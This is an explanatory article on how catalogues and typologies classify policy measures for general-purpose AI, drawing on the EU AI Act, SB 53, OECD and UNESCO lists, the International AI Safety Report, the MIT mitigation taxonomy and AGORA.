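# How policy measures for general-purpose AI are catalogued and classified

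## What is a catalogue of AI policy measures?

A catalogue of AI policy measures is a structured list of things that public authorities do, or could do, to change how organisations develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments, intergovernmental bodies and research groups keep such lists. The lists record each entry's category, and sometimes who has to act and whether the measure is legally binding. They differ in what counts as one entry. The same duty can appear as an idea, as a company practice, as a paragraph of law or as part of an entry for a whole statute, so entries from different lists may not be comparable.

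One example of a policy measure is a duty to report serious incidents. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to death or grave damage to someone's health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission includes incident reporting among the obligations of companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for its top tier of models. The usual argument for the duty is that checks before release miss things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that language models can show unexpected capabilities after deployment, and that a model used in many fields can do harm in many settings.

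A catalogue can list this duty in four forms.

A catalogue entry may be a **policy option**, something a government could adopt. *Deciding how to respond* (Fourie, 2025) gives policymakers a table of possible responses to AI, including state-run dashboards for risk reporting and compulsory public disclosure portals. Entries like these have no date, country or legal text.

An entry in a catalogue of AI policy measures may be a **mitigation**, an action that lowers the likelihood or impact of a risk, whoever takes it and for whatever reason. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents. It files 30 of them, from 11 of the documents, under "incident reporting". The entries describe what an organisation does, not whether any law requires it.

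An entry in a catalogue may be a **provision**, a single passage that sets a duty, a ban, a power or a payment. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched primary legal texts for provisions in four areas, including serious incident reporting. A catalogue of provisions can record who bears a duty and with what legal force. It can also record a confirmed absence, meaning that a completed search found no such provision in a jurisdiction.

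An entry may also be a whole **instrument**, the document that contains the duty and all its other provisions. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policy documents, works this way. Its record of the *EU AI Act* has a summary, an enactment date and thematic tags: nine for risk factors, seven for harms, 32 for governance strategies and one for incentives to comply. The incident duty is one passage in the very long text that those tags describe.

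These forms do not correspond exactly. Saeri and colleagues' incident-reporting category covers near misses as well as actual incidents, but a 2026 comparison of the EU Act with a Californian law, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, found no duty to report near misses. A company could therefore carry out the mitigation in full and do much more than any provision requires.

### Who uses these lists

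Saeri and colleagues intend their list for several kinds of reader. A developer can check its own practices against the list, and an auditor can use it to break a vague assurance job into parts. A regulator whose statute contains only a general obligation, such as "implement appropriate risk controls", can use the subcategories to write measurable criteria. Schwab and colleagues write more for diplomats and comparative researchers, who need to know where national rules could align and where coordination would have to start from scratch.

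Legislators, by contrast, have to choose among measures. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, separates work that identifies options from work that prescribes some of them, and the prescriptive work depends on a particular view of the problem. Expert surveys try to connect the two. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about a list of measures, including one that combines incident reporting with the sharing of security information. Between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the area of risk, agreed that this measure would effectively reduce systemic risk, and 98% thought it technically feasible. These results show strong support for the measure but leave open who should receive the reports and which events should trigger one.

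### General-purpose AI: models, systems and thresholds

Most of these catalogues concern general-purpose AI, and other texts most readily borrow their definition of it from Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, splits the definition into parts. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, however its maker markets it, and other developers can build it into a variety of products. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and it leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It also mentions training on large amounts of data by self-supervision, which for text means hiding words and training the model to fill the gaps. The Act introduces this with the word "including", so self-supervision is typical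 but not required.

Most people can't use a model on its own. Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI*, a New Zealand fact sheet on the Act, explains that a general-purpose AI system adds components such as hardware, software and a user interface. According to the law firm CMS, a system built on a general-purpose model counts as general-purpose only if it can itself serve a variety of purposes. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject would qualify, but a tool that uses the same model only to sort insurance claims probably would not.

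The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. An insurer that buys the claims tool is a deployer. The firm that sold the tool is the system's provider, and the company that trained the underlying model is the model's provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but Article 3 of the consolidated text of 27 July still defines all three terms.

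An incident duty could fall on any of these three firms, and the choice matters because they have different information. The insurer deals with the customer whose claim the tool wrongly refused. The model's provider doesn't see the insurer's individual customers, but it may be the only party able to notice the same fault in forty different products.

There is disagreement over how far governments should target models at all. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target. Systems that screen tenants, score borrowers or rank job applicants raise similar concerns about fairness and due process, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, legal documents or computer code, and each use raises different concerns. These uses mostly share technical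 features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. General-purpose models are also harder to test because, unlike a hiring tool, they have no specific intended task to be scored against. Wang and colleagues conclude that model-level rules end up broad and shallow, and they would prefer regulation based on uses and impacts.

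The argument for regulating the model itself is that some dangers are fixed before anyone uses it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on training data and safety tuning, and every product built on the model inherits the result, so policing applications one at a time would be slow. The two positions suit different harms and conflict less than they seem to. A rule about use works better when the harm depends on context, as with an unfair refusal of credit. When the harm follows from a capability that works anywhere, such as help with building a weapon, the model's provider is better placed to prevent it.

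Legislators who regulate models have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, to decide which models to cover. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and hence systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, the American term for a general-purpose model) whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold.

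| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What the line does | Raises a presumption of systemic risk within the wider class of general-purpose models | Forms part of the definition of a frontier model |
| Events to report | "Serious incidents" | "Critical safety incidents" |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's compute threshold and below California's. The reportable events also differ, since California's "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU regime. A catalogue is right to file both laws under "incident reporting", but the label doesn't show that they differ in which companies must report and what they must report.

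Compute thresholds also affect which jurisdictions a catalogue covers. Schwab and colleagues used California's threshold of 10²⁶ to decide which jurisdictions host no frontier developer. Their sample includes France and Canada because outside estimates put the compute of Mistral AI and Cohere, the leading model developers there, below that threshold. The sample might have been different with a threshold of 10²⁵.

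The objection about proxies is weaker against a duty to report incidents than against most model-level rules. Compute determines only who has this duty, and in the EU at least, the content of their reports depends on harm that has already happened.

### Two older ways of sorting measures

Researchers were classifying government action long before AI policy existed, and two of their schemes come up often in this field. Both are simple enough to apply to the measures that AI catalogues list most often.

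Christopher Hood's 1983 scheme sorts measures by the resource government uses. IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017) lists four: nodality (being at the centre of social and information networks), authority (the legal power to command or prohibit), treasure (money and other assets it can exchange) and organisation (a stock of people and skills). Hood also distinguishes between using a resource to find out about society (a "detector") and using it to influence society (an "effector"), which gives eight categories. An incident-reporting duty, for example, is a detector.

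Evert Vedung's 1998 scheme classifies policy measures by how much force the government applies. Governments can use regulation to command, economic means to reward or charge, and information to persuade, a division nicknamed "sticks, carrots and sermons". Coercion also varies within each class. For example, a prohibition is more coercive than a licence. Fourie finds that the two schemes overlap heavily, with sticks close to authority, carrots close to treasure and partly to organisation, and sermons mostly matching nodality.

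Four common measures would sort roughly as follows.

| Measure | Hood | Vedung | Where else it could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm that AI causes | Authority | Regulation | Economic means, since it works on companies through the cost of damages |
| Duty to disclose how a model was built and tested | Authority | Regulation | Nodality and information, since it supplies facts to regulators or the public |
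| Risk management across a model's life | Authority, if a law requires it | Regulation | Nodality and information, if government only publishes guidance |
| Public money for safety research | Treasure | Economic means | Organisation, if a state institute does the research |

The categories in the last column overlap, which good categories should not do. *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research* (Capano and Engeli, 2022) attributes this problem to measures that use several resources at once. A tax needs a law behind it and also moves money, so it belongs under both authority and treasure. Liability is similarly hard to place under Vedung's scheme, because the rule is a command but companies also see it as money they might have to pay. It is easier to place under Hood's scheme, because the company pays the damages to the victim and the government spends none of its own treasure.

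Reporting is among the hardest measures to classify. Capano and Engeli call it "double-sided", because it can enforce compliance or help people learn from mistakes. If government publishes the reports, reporting may also work as an incentive, since companies dislike public blame. Two incident-reporting duties with identical wording could therefore belong in different categories, depending on whether the reports go to a confidential register or a public website. Capano and Engeli also consider funding schemes almost impossible to classify without the details of each one.

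A measure that fits two categories can be listed under both. Fourie lists compulsory AI impact assessments under both nodality and authority, with the label "hybrid", but lists compulsory disclosure portals under nodality alone, although they too combine a command with a flow of information. The inconsistency is small, and Fourie presents the table as illustrative, but it suggests that allowing double listings does not settle which measures should get them.

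Neither scheme is clearly the better choice. Capano and Engeli rate Vedung's as the simplest of the five they compare, but they rate it low on reliability and expect its "information" class to end up holding every measure that is neither a rule nor money. Hood's is somewhat more reliable because its four resources are recognisable in most countries, but it has little room for measures that government did not design. This matters for AI because an agreement among developers to share incident reports, for example, would have no obvious place in Hood's scheme, though it would fit easily in a list of mitigations.

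### Three kinds of catalogue

Existing catalogues fall into three broad kinds, and the difference lies in what an entry is evidence of.

A list of options sets out what governments could do. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published one in *AI's potential futures*. Its ten priority actions include liability rules, disclosure, risk management and investment in safety research. An action's inclusion in the list is evidence that the OECD recommends it, but not that any country has taken it.

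An inventory records what already exists. AGORA, for example, is an inventory whose entries are documents that a reader can open and check. Schwab and colleagues complain that such inventories often record which instruments a jurisdiction has and their status, but not which duties those instruments impose or on whom. Their own dataset is also an inventory, but its unit is the provision rather than the document.

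A list of mitigations collects protective actions, mainly by companies. The example here is the taxonomy by Saeri and colleagues. It overlaps with the other two kinds, since ten of its entries come from a Californian bill, SB 1047, and 16 from a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its counts measure how often the 13 source documents propose an action, and Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency does not necessarily reflect importance or adoption. Protections against conflicts of interest account for only eight of the 831 entries, which could mean that companies neglect them or just that few of the 13 documents mention them.

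## What do the catalogues of intergovernmental bodies contain?

The OECD keeps a list of ten AI policy priorities and a database of AI policies that governments have reported. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, sorts AI laws into nine approaches. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments asked for but independent researchers write, describes ways of managing risk and the evidence for them.

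### The OECD's ten priorities

The ten priorities date from 14 November 2024 and appear in the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). They draw on the work of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which had seventy members according to PPC Land's *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*. The group used research, discussion and a survey of its members to identify 66 policy options, 38 risks and 21 benefits. The OECD (2024) then cut each list to ten.

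The ten risks are cyberattacks, manipulation and disinformation, races between developers that put speed before safety, AI systems with objectives that don't match human intentions, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems, invasive surveillance, governments that can't keep up with the technology, opaque systems that are hard to hold to account, and growing inequality. The OECD's web summary does not pair these risks with its priorities. The pairings in the last column below are an interpretation based on similar wording.

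| Priority | What the OECD asks for | Closest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules, especially on liability | Settle who is responsible when AI causes harm | Opacity and weak accountability; governments falling behind |
| Limits on harmful uses | Draw "red lines" around uses that severely infringe human rights or invite misuse | Surveillance; manipulation |
| Disclosure | Have developers disclose how they built and tested their models, especially for high-risk uses | Opacity and weak accountability |
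| Risk management across the life cycle | Have organisations assess possible harms before deployment and monitor performance afterwards | Incidents in critical systems |
| Less competitive racing | Work with other governments on global safety standards | Races between developers |
| Safety research | Fund work on explaining AI systems, aligning them with human values and evaluating their capabilities | Mismatched objectives; opacity |
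| Preparing the workforce | Provide retraining and lifelong learning | Inequality, in part |
| Empowering civil society | Involve outside groups in AI policy and help them use AI for public benefit | None directly |
| Less concentration of power | Protect competition, strengthen regulators, support public digital goods and cooperate across borders | Concentration of power; inequality |
| Policies for specific benefits | Offer incentives for AI in fields such as health care and climate | None; it answers the list of benefits |

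Only two of the OECD's priorities, on racing and on concentration of power, restate a risk as something to reduce. Cyberattacks come first in its list of ten risks but have no priority of their own. The closest priorities are red lines, which cover uses prone to misuse, and safety research, which includes evaluating dangerous capabilities. Job displacement has a priority but is not one of the ten risks.

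The list also mixes very different kinds of items. Liability and disclosure are rules that a legislature could draft. Safety research is a matter of spending, and the civil society item concerns who takes part in making policy. Reducing racing and reducing concentration of power are aims, and the OECD names at least four separate means of achieving the second. This mix makes progress hard to count. One can check whether a country has an AI liability law, but a country could pursue "less concentration of power" through a merger rule, a larger budget for the regulator or a public computing centre.

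The priorities are also worded more firmly in some summaries than in others. In the OECD's own web summary, red-line uses "should be explicitly banned" and developers should have to disclose key information. DataGuidance's *OECD publishes report on future AI risks, benefits, and policy* is softer. It has governments consider ways to restrict or prevent some systems and choose between "requiring or promoting" disclosure, so disclosure could be voluntary. The web summary also directs its risk management priority at organisations that deploy AI, while DataGuidance's version does not specify who is responsible. This matters a good deal for general-purpose models, because the provider does much of the testing. Anyone adding these priorities to another catalogue should work from the full paper.

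The paper also reviews existing policies and remaining gaps. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) had already listed such a review among the group's tasks. The gaps the OECD names in its web summary mostly concern governments' own capacity. Regulators struggle to keep pace with the technology, which can leave businesses and the public unsure who is liable. Governments have started to build foresight programmes but need to invest more in them, and they could think harder about long-term scenarios in which very advanced AI displaces workers and changes wages.

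The list is now two years old, and its evidence is older, since the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) already contains the first survey results. It predates California's SB 53 and the final EU code of practice, but its headings are general enough to still apply. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on three newer OECD publications: a set of scenarios for AI progress to 2030, an index of how far countries carry out the OECD's AI recommendations, and a study of incidents in the media. These cover forecasting and measurement and do not rank policy options again. The OECD's newest set of options is in a tool it built partly from its database of national policies.

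### The Policy Navigator

That database is the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, which the OECD (2025) describes as a live collection from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. It replaced an older database that held over 800 initiatives from 69 contributors in early 2023, counting the EU as one. At its launch, the Navigator covered over 1,300 initiatives. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the documentation for the newer tool, gives totals of 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents.

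This growth is a poor measure of how active governments have become, because some of it comes from better searching. Before the toolkit's release, OECD staff looked for missing initiatives and uploaded them. The OECD also planned to import initiatives from a separate EU monitoring project in late 2025. The number of jurisdictions stayed at "more than 80" over the same period, so the collection has grown mostly by adding more initiatives per jurisdiction.

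OECD analysts and national contact points (officials appointed by their governments) enter the records. New submissions appear on the site immediately. Analysts and contact points review them afterwards, and the contact points carry out their validation twice a year. The OECD does not vet entries for effectiveness. Submission is voluntary, so a missing record is only weak evidence that a country has no such policy, since its contact point may not have entered it yet.

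A record in the OECD's catalogue gives the initiative's name, an overview, a category, a type, a status and a start year. It may also show whether the initiative is binding, which sectors it targets and which of the OECD's AI principles it relates to, and link to the official text. The record for the *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, for example, has the type "Regulation", the status "Active" and the start year 2025. It lists six of the ten principles, and a list that broad does little to distinguish one law from another.

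The older database classified initiatives by type in more detail. OECD guidance gave contributors a list of 25 policy instruments in four groups: governance, financial support, enablers and other incentives, and guidance and regulation. If none fitted, contributors picked the closest. The survey behind the database also covered each initiative's budget and whether anyone had evaluated it. This information would help a government that wanted to copy a policy, but neither the health data record nor the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Act (AI ACT)* record shows a field for it.

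The Navigator catalogues "initiatives", a looser unit than a document or a provision. The European entries include regulations, a joint undertaking that runs supercomputers, model contract clauses for public buyers, and InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment. Some entries are unfinished. For example, the Navigator has an entry for itself under its other name, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025). A national contact point added the entry in July 2025 and an analyst updated it that December, but the overview still reads only "To be determined".

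### One record: the EU Code of Practice

The record most relevant to general-purpose AI is the OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026). An OECD analyst added it on 21 July 2026 and updated it a week later. The overview is fuller than most. It gives the Code's legal basis in Article 56 of the AI Act, outlines the chapters, and describes a drafting process that began in November 2024 and involved over 1,000 participants. It also gives the maximum fine for breaching the underlying duties, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

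The record's overview says the final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is "targeted for May 2025". The European Commission published that version in July 2025, a year before the analyst created the record. The record also describes four chapters, while the final Code has three, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The record's text is probably based on an early draft.

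The mistake about legal force is more serious. According to the record, following the Code creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators must assume a company complies unless someone shows otherwise. The AI Act as adopted gives that status to harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers may use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but this puts them in a weaker position than a presumption of conformity would. The overview also lists companies that took part in the drafting but not those that signed. Incident reporting appears only in a bracketed list, without details of who must report or how soon.

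The record is useful for finding the Code, but a researcher should consult the Code itself for its content. Errors in such records can spread because other catalogues reuse the records. For instance, the consultancy Oxera (2026) bases its map of European AI policies on the OECD's database, and the map's January 2026 edition added seven policies that were new to the database.

### From records back to options

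The AI Policy Toolkit uses the Navigator to help governments find gaps in their own policies. Its questionnaire has six pillars:

- governance and institutions
- research, investment and commercialisation
- energy, connectivity and compute
- data governance
- adoption and use
- human capital and education

Each pillar contains actions, such as adopting a national AI strategy or setting up an AI regulator, and officials mark each action as absent, planned, in progress or implemented.

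This avoids the mixture of levels in the ten priorities, since every option is something a government either has or lacks. The descriptions of the six pillars include transparency requirements and oversight bodies, but they don't mention liability, prohibited uses, competitive racing or safety research. A government could therefore complete the questionnaire without encountering several of the OECD's own priorities from 2024. The toolkit serves countries that are still building their AI policy, which probably explains much of the difference in coverage.

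Two design choices limit what the toolkit can reveal. Its lowest answer is "No/Don't know", which doesn't distinguish a missing policy from an official who doesn't know whether one exists. The first release also leaves out any policy priority for which the OECD's documents contain no example, so the questionnaire can't identify a measure as a gap if no government has reported it. New kinds of measure for frontier AI are the most likely to lack examples.

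The toolkit doesn't rank or grade its examples. Participants in a Latin American workshop had asked for a tool that would guide governments without evaluating them. Language models do most of the selection. Three models assess whether each document addresses a given policy option, and if at least two agree with enough confidence, the example appears without further review. OECD analysts check the less certain cases. The OECD has not yet calibrated the models' judgements against a fixed set of human judgements.

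### UNESCO's nine approaches

UNESCO's list sorts legislation into nine approaches. Juan David Gutiérrez, of the University of Los Andes in Colombia, wrote it for members of parliament. The list appeared in a consultation paper that UNESCO released in August 2024 (Gutiérrez, 2024), which received over 100 responses. *Governing AI* (Gutiérrez, 2026) keeps the nine approaches but changes some definitions and many examples. The table follows the order of the 2024 paper, and the 2026 version swaps the positions of transparency mandates and the adaptation of existing laws.

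| Approach | What legislators do | Main examples in 2024 | Main examples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | State values that should guide AI | Peru's law; bills in Brazil, Colombia and Costa Rica; a UK white paper | Peru's law; a Philippine bill; the UK white paper |
| Standards | Rely on technical standards to give rules detail | EU AI Act | EU AI Act |
| Agile and experimentalist | Let firms test products under supervision and looser rules | EU AI Act; UK white paper; Brazilian bill | EU AI Act; South Korea's AI Act |
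| Facilitating and enabling | Build skills, infrastructure and research | Three US bills; Peru's law; proposals in Panama and Colombia | Japan's and South Korea's AI Acts; Peru's law |
| Adapting existing laws | Amend sectoral or general laws | EU data protection law (GDPR); bills in Colombia and Argentina | GDPR; a Colombian criminal law |
| Transparency mandates | Require information about AI systems | French law on public algorithms; EU AI Act; Latin American bills | French law; EU AI Act; South Korea's AI Act |
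| Risk-based | Match duties to the level of risk | Canada's directive on automated decisions; EU AI Act | EU AI Act; South Korea's AI Act |
| Rights-based | Protect individual rights with binding rules | GDPR; Brazilian bill | GDPR; Kenya's data protection law; Brazilian and Philippine bills |
| Liability | Assign responsibility and sanctions | EU AI Act fines; EU civil liability proposals; Brazilian bill | EU AI Act fines |

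Gutiérrez stresses that laws often combine approaches. In the 2026 version, the EU AI Act is an example of five of the nine approaches, and South Korea's Act is an example of four. The approaches therefore describe parts of laws better than whole laws, and a country will often have taken several.

The order is meant to run from light-touch to demanding, although Gutiérrez does not present later approaches as better. It works well at the beginning, since a law that contains only principles imposes no specific duties, but less well further on. The AI Act's outright bans come under the risk-based approach, in seventh place, while the fines for breaking them come under liability, in ninth. "Adapting existing laws" has no natural place on the scale, because an amendment can be mild or severe. Colombia's 2025 law, for example, increases criminal penalties for impersonation with AI, which is more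 coercive than the approach's position in the middle of the order suggests.

Gutiérrez defines the liability category to include criminal, administrative and civil liability. The 2024 examples covered part of that range, because the Brazilian bill included both fines and rules on compensation for people harmed by AI. In the 2026 examples, only the AI Act's fines remain. The OECD's first priority concerns who is responsible when AI causes harm, which a fine for breaching a regulation doesn't settle. A country could match UNESCO's example and still leave it unclear whom an injured person could sue, so the two "liability" entries should not count as the same measure.

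The definition of the standards approach also changed. Under the 2024 definition, the state delegates some or all of its regulatory power to the bodies that write standards. Under the 2026 definition, legislators refer to standards to make binding rules more precise, and may reward companies that follow them. The newer definition fits the AI Act better, because a standard gives a company one way to show compliance while the legal duty stays in the Act.

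The scheme barely covers general-purpose AI. Gutiérrez's 2024 paper included "systemic" among the AI Act's levels of risk, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The 2026 version lists only unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, and its main text mentions general-purpose models just once, in a passage on standards. The 2026 version is also limited to national and supranational legislatures, which excludes California's SB 53, yet it includes the UK white paper, which is a government proposal and not a law.

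### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cover only general-purpose AI, and concentrate on "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of its capabilities. They sort these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The chapter on risk management then uses a different arrangement, with five parts:

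1. technical and institutional challenges
2. risk management practices
3. technical safeguards and monitoring
4. open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download
5. building societal resilience, so that society can better withstand harm

The practices take up the most space, about fifteen of the chapter's fifty pages. Of these, IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights threat modelling (working out how harm could come about), capability evaluations and incident reporting. Another recurring idea is to layer several safeguards, because any one of them can fail.

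None of the five parts is about policy options, and neither liability nor public research funding has its own heading. This arrangement suits a list of mitigations. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. According to Xavier, they also find limited evidence on how well these practices work in the real world. Inclusion in the chapter therefore does not prove that a practice works.

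Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, because they see their task as summarising evidence for decision-makers. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Science can inform that choice, but judging which mistake is worse is partly political.

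The report's origins probably matter too. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and the EU, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report does not name the United States as a nominator. The nominators seem unlikely to all agree on a set of rules. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full control of the content.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* correctly states that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, but IISD's headline says the experts recommend solutions. IISD's reading is partly understandable, because explaining why layered safeguards are more robust comes close to advising people to use them.

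The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The new edition, with its narrow focus, leaves these to other assessments, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

### How the four lists compare

| List | What an entry is | Who stands behind it | General-purpose AI |
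|---|---|---|---|
| OECD priorities, 2024 | A measure or aim that the OECD recommends | The OECD, with advice from its expert group | Not treated separately |
| OECD Policy Navigator, live | An initiative that a government or organisation has taken or plans | Contact points and analysts, with no test of effectiveness | Covered by some records, such as the one for the EU Code |
| UNESCO approaches, 2024 and 2026 | A method of legislating, with examples | The author; the views are not necessarily UNESCO's | One passing mention in 2026 |
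| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | A practice or safeguard, with evidence | The chair and writing team; the panel only advised | The whole subject |

None of these lists binds governments. Only the OECD's priorities recommend which measures to adopt, and they treat AI as a single field. The Safety Report offers the most on general-purpose models but does not recommend policies. A legislator who wants intergovernmental advice on frontier AI specifically has to combine the two, for example by taking disclosure from the OECD's list and looking in the Safety Report for evidence on what developers can usefully measure and disclose.

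The lists treat the duty to report serious incidents differently. It is not one of the OECD's ten priorities, though monitoring after deployment comes close. In the Navigator, it is a detail within the record for the EU Code. Gutiérrez's 2024 paper puts a Chilean proposal for a public register of serious incidents under transparency. The 2026 version replaces it with a South Korean duty to monitor and respond to AI accidents, under the risk-based approach. In the Safety Report, incident reporting is a risk management practice whose main purpose is to gather more evidence.

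## How do researchers build a classification from laws and proposals?

Researchers who classify AI measures decide what belongs in the collection, find documents, divide them into entries, draft categories, test the categories on new texts and revise them. Each step affects what the catalogue appears to show, and two projects have published enough about their methods for readers to see how. MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which Saeri and colleagues released in December 2025, sorts actions that reduce risk. AGORA, the archive that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs through its Emerging Technology Observatory, tags laws and policy documents.

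### Setting the scope

Saeri and colleagues included only mitigations, which they defined broadly enough to cover both a company's ethics board and a statutory reporting duty. But a mitigation had to be an action, which later caused problems with items such as "safety culture".

AGORA applies its scope test to whole documents. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that the archive accepts laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. Both adverbs need interpretation, so screeners follow written rules. A bill fails the test if it mentions AI only in passing, or only in text without legal effect such as "findings of Congress". A document can pass without using the words "artificial intelligence" if it deals with, say, algorithmic decision-making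 or self-driving vehicles.

The word "directly" excludes many older laws that cover AI only because they are general. For example, AGORA excludes the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 but includes guidance on applying it to racially discriminatory AI. Arnold and colleagues drew the line there because there is no clear limit to which general laws bear on AI, and people can dispute whether any one statute applies. This exclusion matters most for liability. Someone injured by an AI system in the United States would probably sue under ordinary tort law, the judge-made rules on compensation for harm, which AGORA leaves out.

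The scope test can also affect research that uses the archive. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 684 US federal documents from AGORA mention each of 14 sectors, and compared the results with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to AI risks. Finance and health care received less attention than the ratings would suggest. But both sectors have a lot of regulation that is not specific to AI, so the gap may be in the archive rather than in the law. Hung and colleagues warn that low coverage does not show that a sector is badly governed.

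### Finding the documents

For the MIT taxonomy, Saeri and colleagues picked documents deliberately and did not attempt a systematic search. They began with a set of frameworks from 2023 to 2025, followed up the references, and looked for other work by prominent authors and organisations. The team screened candidates informally and left out documents in languages other than English. This gave them 13 documents, listed here with the number of mitigations from each:

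- Official texts: the generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency (203); the UK science department's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (170); the third draft of the EU's code of practice (16); and California's Senate Bill 1047 (10).
- Frameworks for managing risk: a catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues (83), a standards profile by Barrett and colleagues (80), the *Unified Control Framework* by Eisenberg and colleagues (42), and a frontier AI framework by Campos and colleagues (20).
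- Expert surveys: one by Schuett and colleagues (51) and one by Uuk and colleagues (28).
- Reviews and assessments: the Future of Life Institute's 2024 *AI Safety Index* (87), the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (26), and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* by Casper and colleagues (15).

This method is quick, but documents that a team finds through one another's references are likely to share ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 13 independent sources. Saeri and colleagues also found that these documents mostly concern organisations that build or deploy the most capable models. They contain comparatively little about regulators, buyers, users or affected communities, and the finished taxonomy has a subcategory for company boards but none for courts.

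AGORA has no fixed sample. Its screeners go through official sources such as Congress.gov and the Federal Register, other organisations' trackers, and researchers' lists on particular topics. One of the trackers is the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, so some overlap between AGORA and the OECD's catalogue is expected and is not independent confirmation. A single screener decides whether to include each item, and can consult the team on difficult cases.

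According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, AGORA aims to include all US federal laws and regulations since 2020 that pass the scope test, whether enacted or proposed, and all executive orders, with a delay of no more than a few months. The team collects state and foreign documents as it comes across them and does not claim they are representative.

The archive has grown quickly since its launch in July 2024, when it had 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of which were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, used a version with 947 documents in 7,893 segments. CSET's *Expanded collaboration to boost critical AI governance data and tracking tool* gives the current size as "1,000+" documents. It also announces that teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University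 will help with sourcing and annotation alongside the original partner, Purdue University. The newest release is version 1.30.0 of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), dated 16 June 2026. The archive is still mostly American, as Hung and colleagues' 684 federal documents alone make up about two-thirds of it.

Mathur and colleagues discovered by accident how missing documents can cause errors. They built a system that searches AGORA for relevant segments and gives them to a language model, which answers a user's question. Some of their 300 test questions concerned recent policies that were not yet in the archive. In those cases the search often returned older documents on a related subject, from which the model could draw a confident but wrong answer. The search also sometimes returned text from the wrong country, because governments reuse each other's terminology.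 A human researcher using the archive could make the same mistakes.

### Cutting documents into entries

Each entry in the MIT database is one mitigation, listed under the name the source gave it, if any. The number of entries from a document depends heavily on how finely the document divides its advice. NIST's profile gave 203 entries and the *International AI Safety Report* only 26. NIST and the UK science department together account for 373 of the 831 entries, or 45%, so the taxonomy's percentages partly reflect how two government bodies arrange their documents. People extracted the mitigations because the language models that the team tried sometimes invented, merged or missed them.

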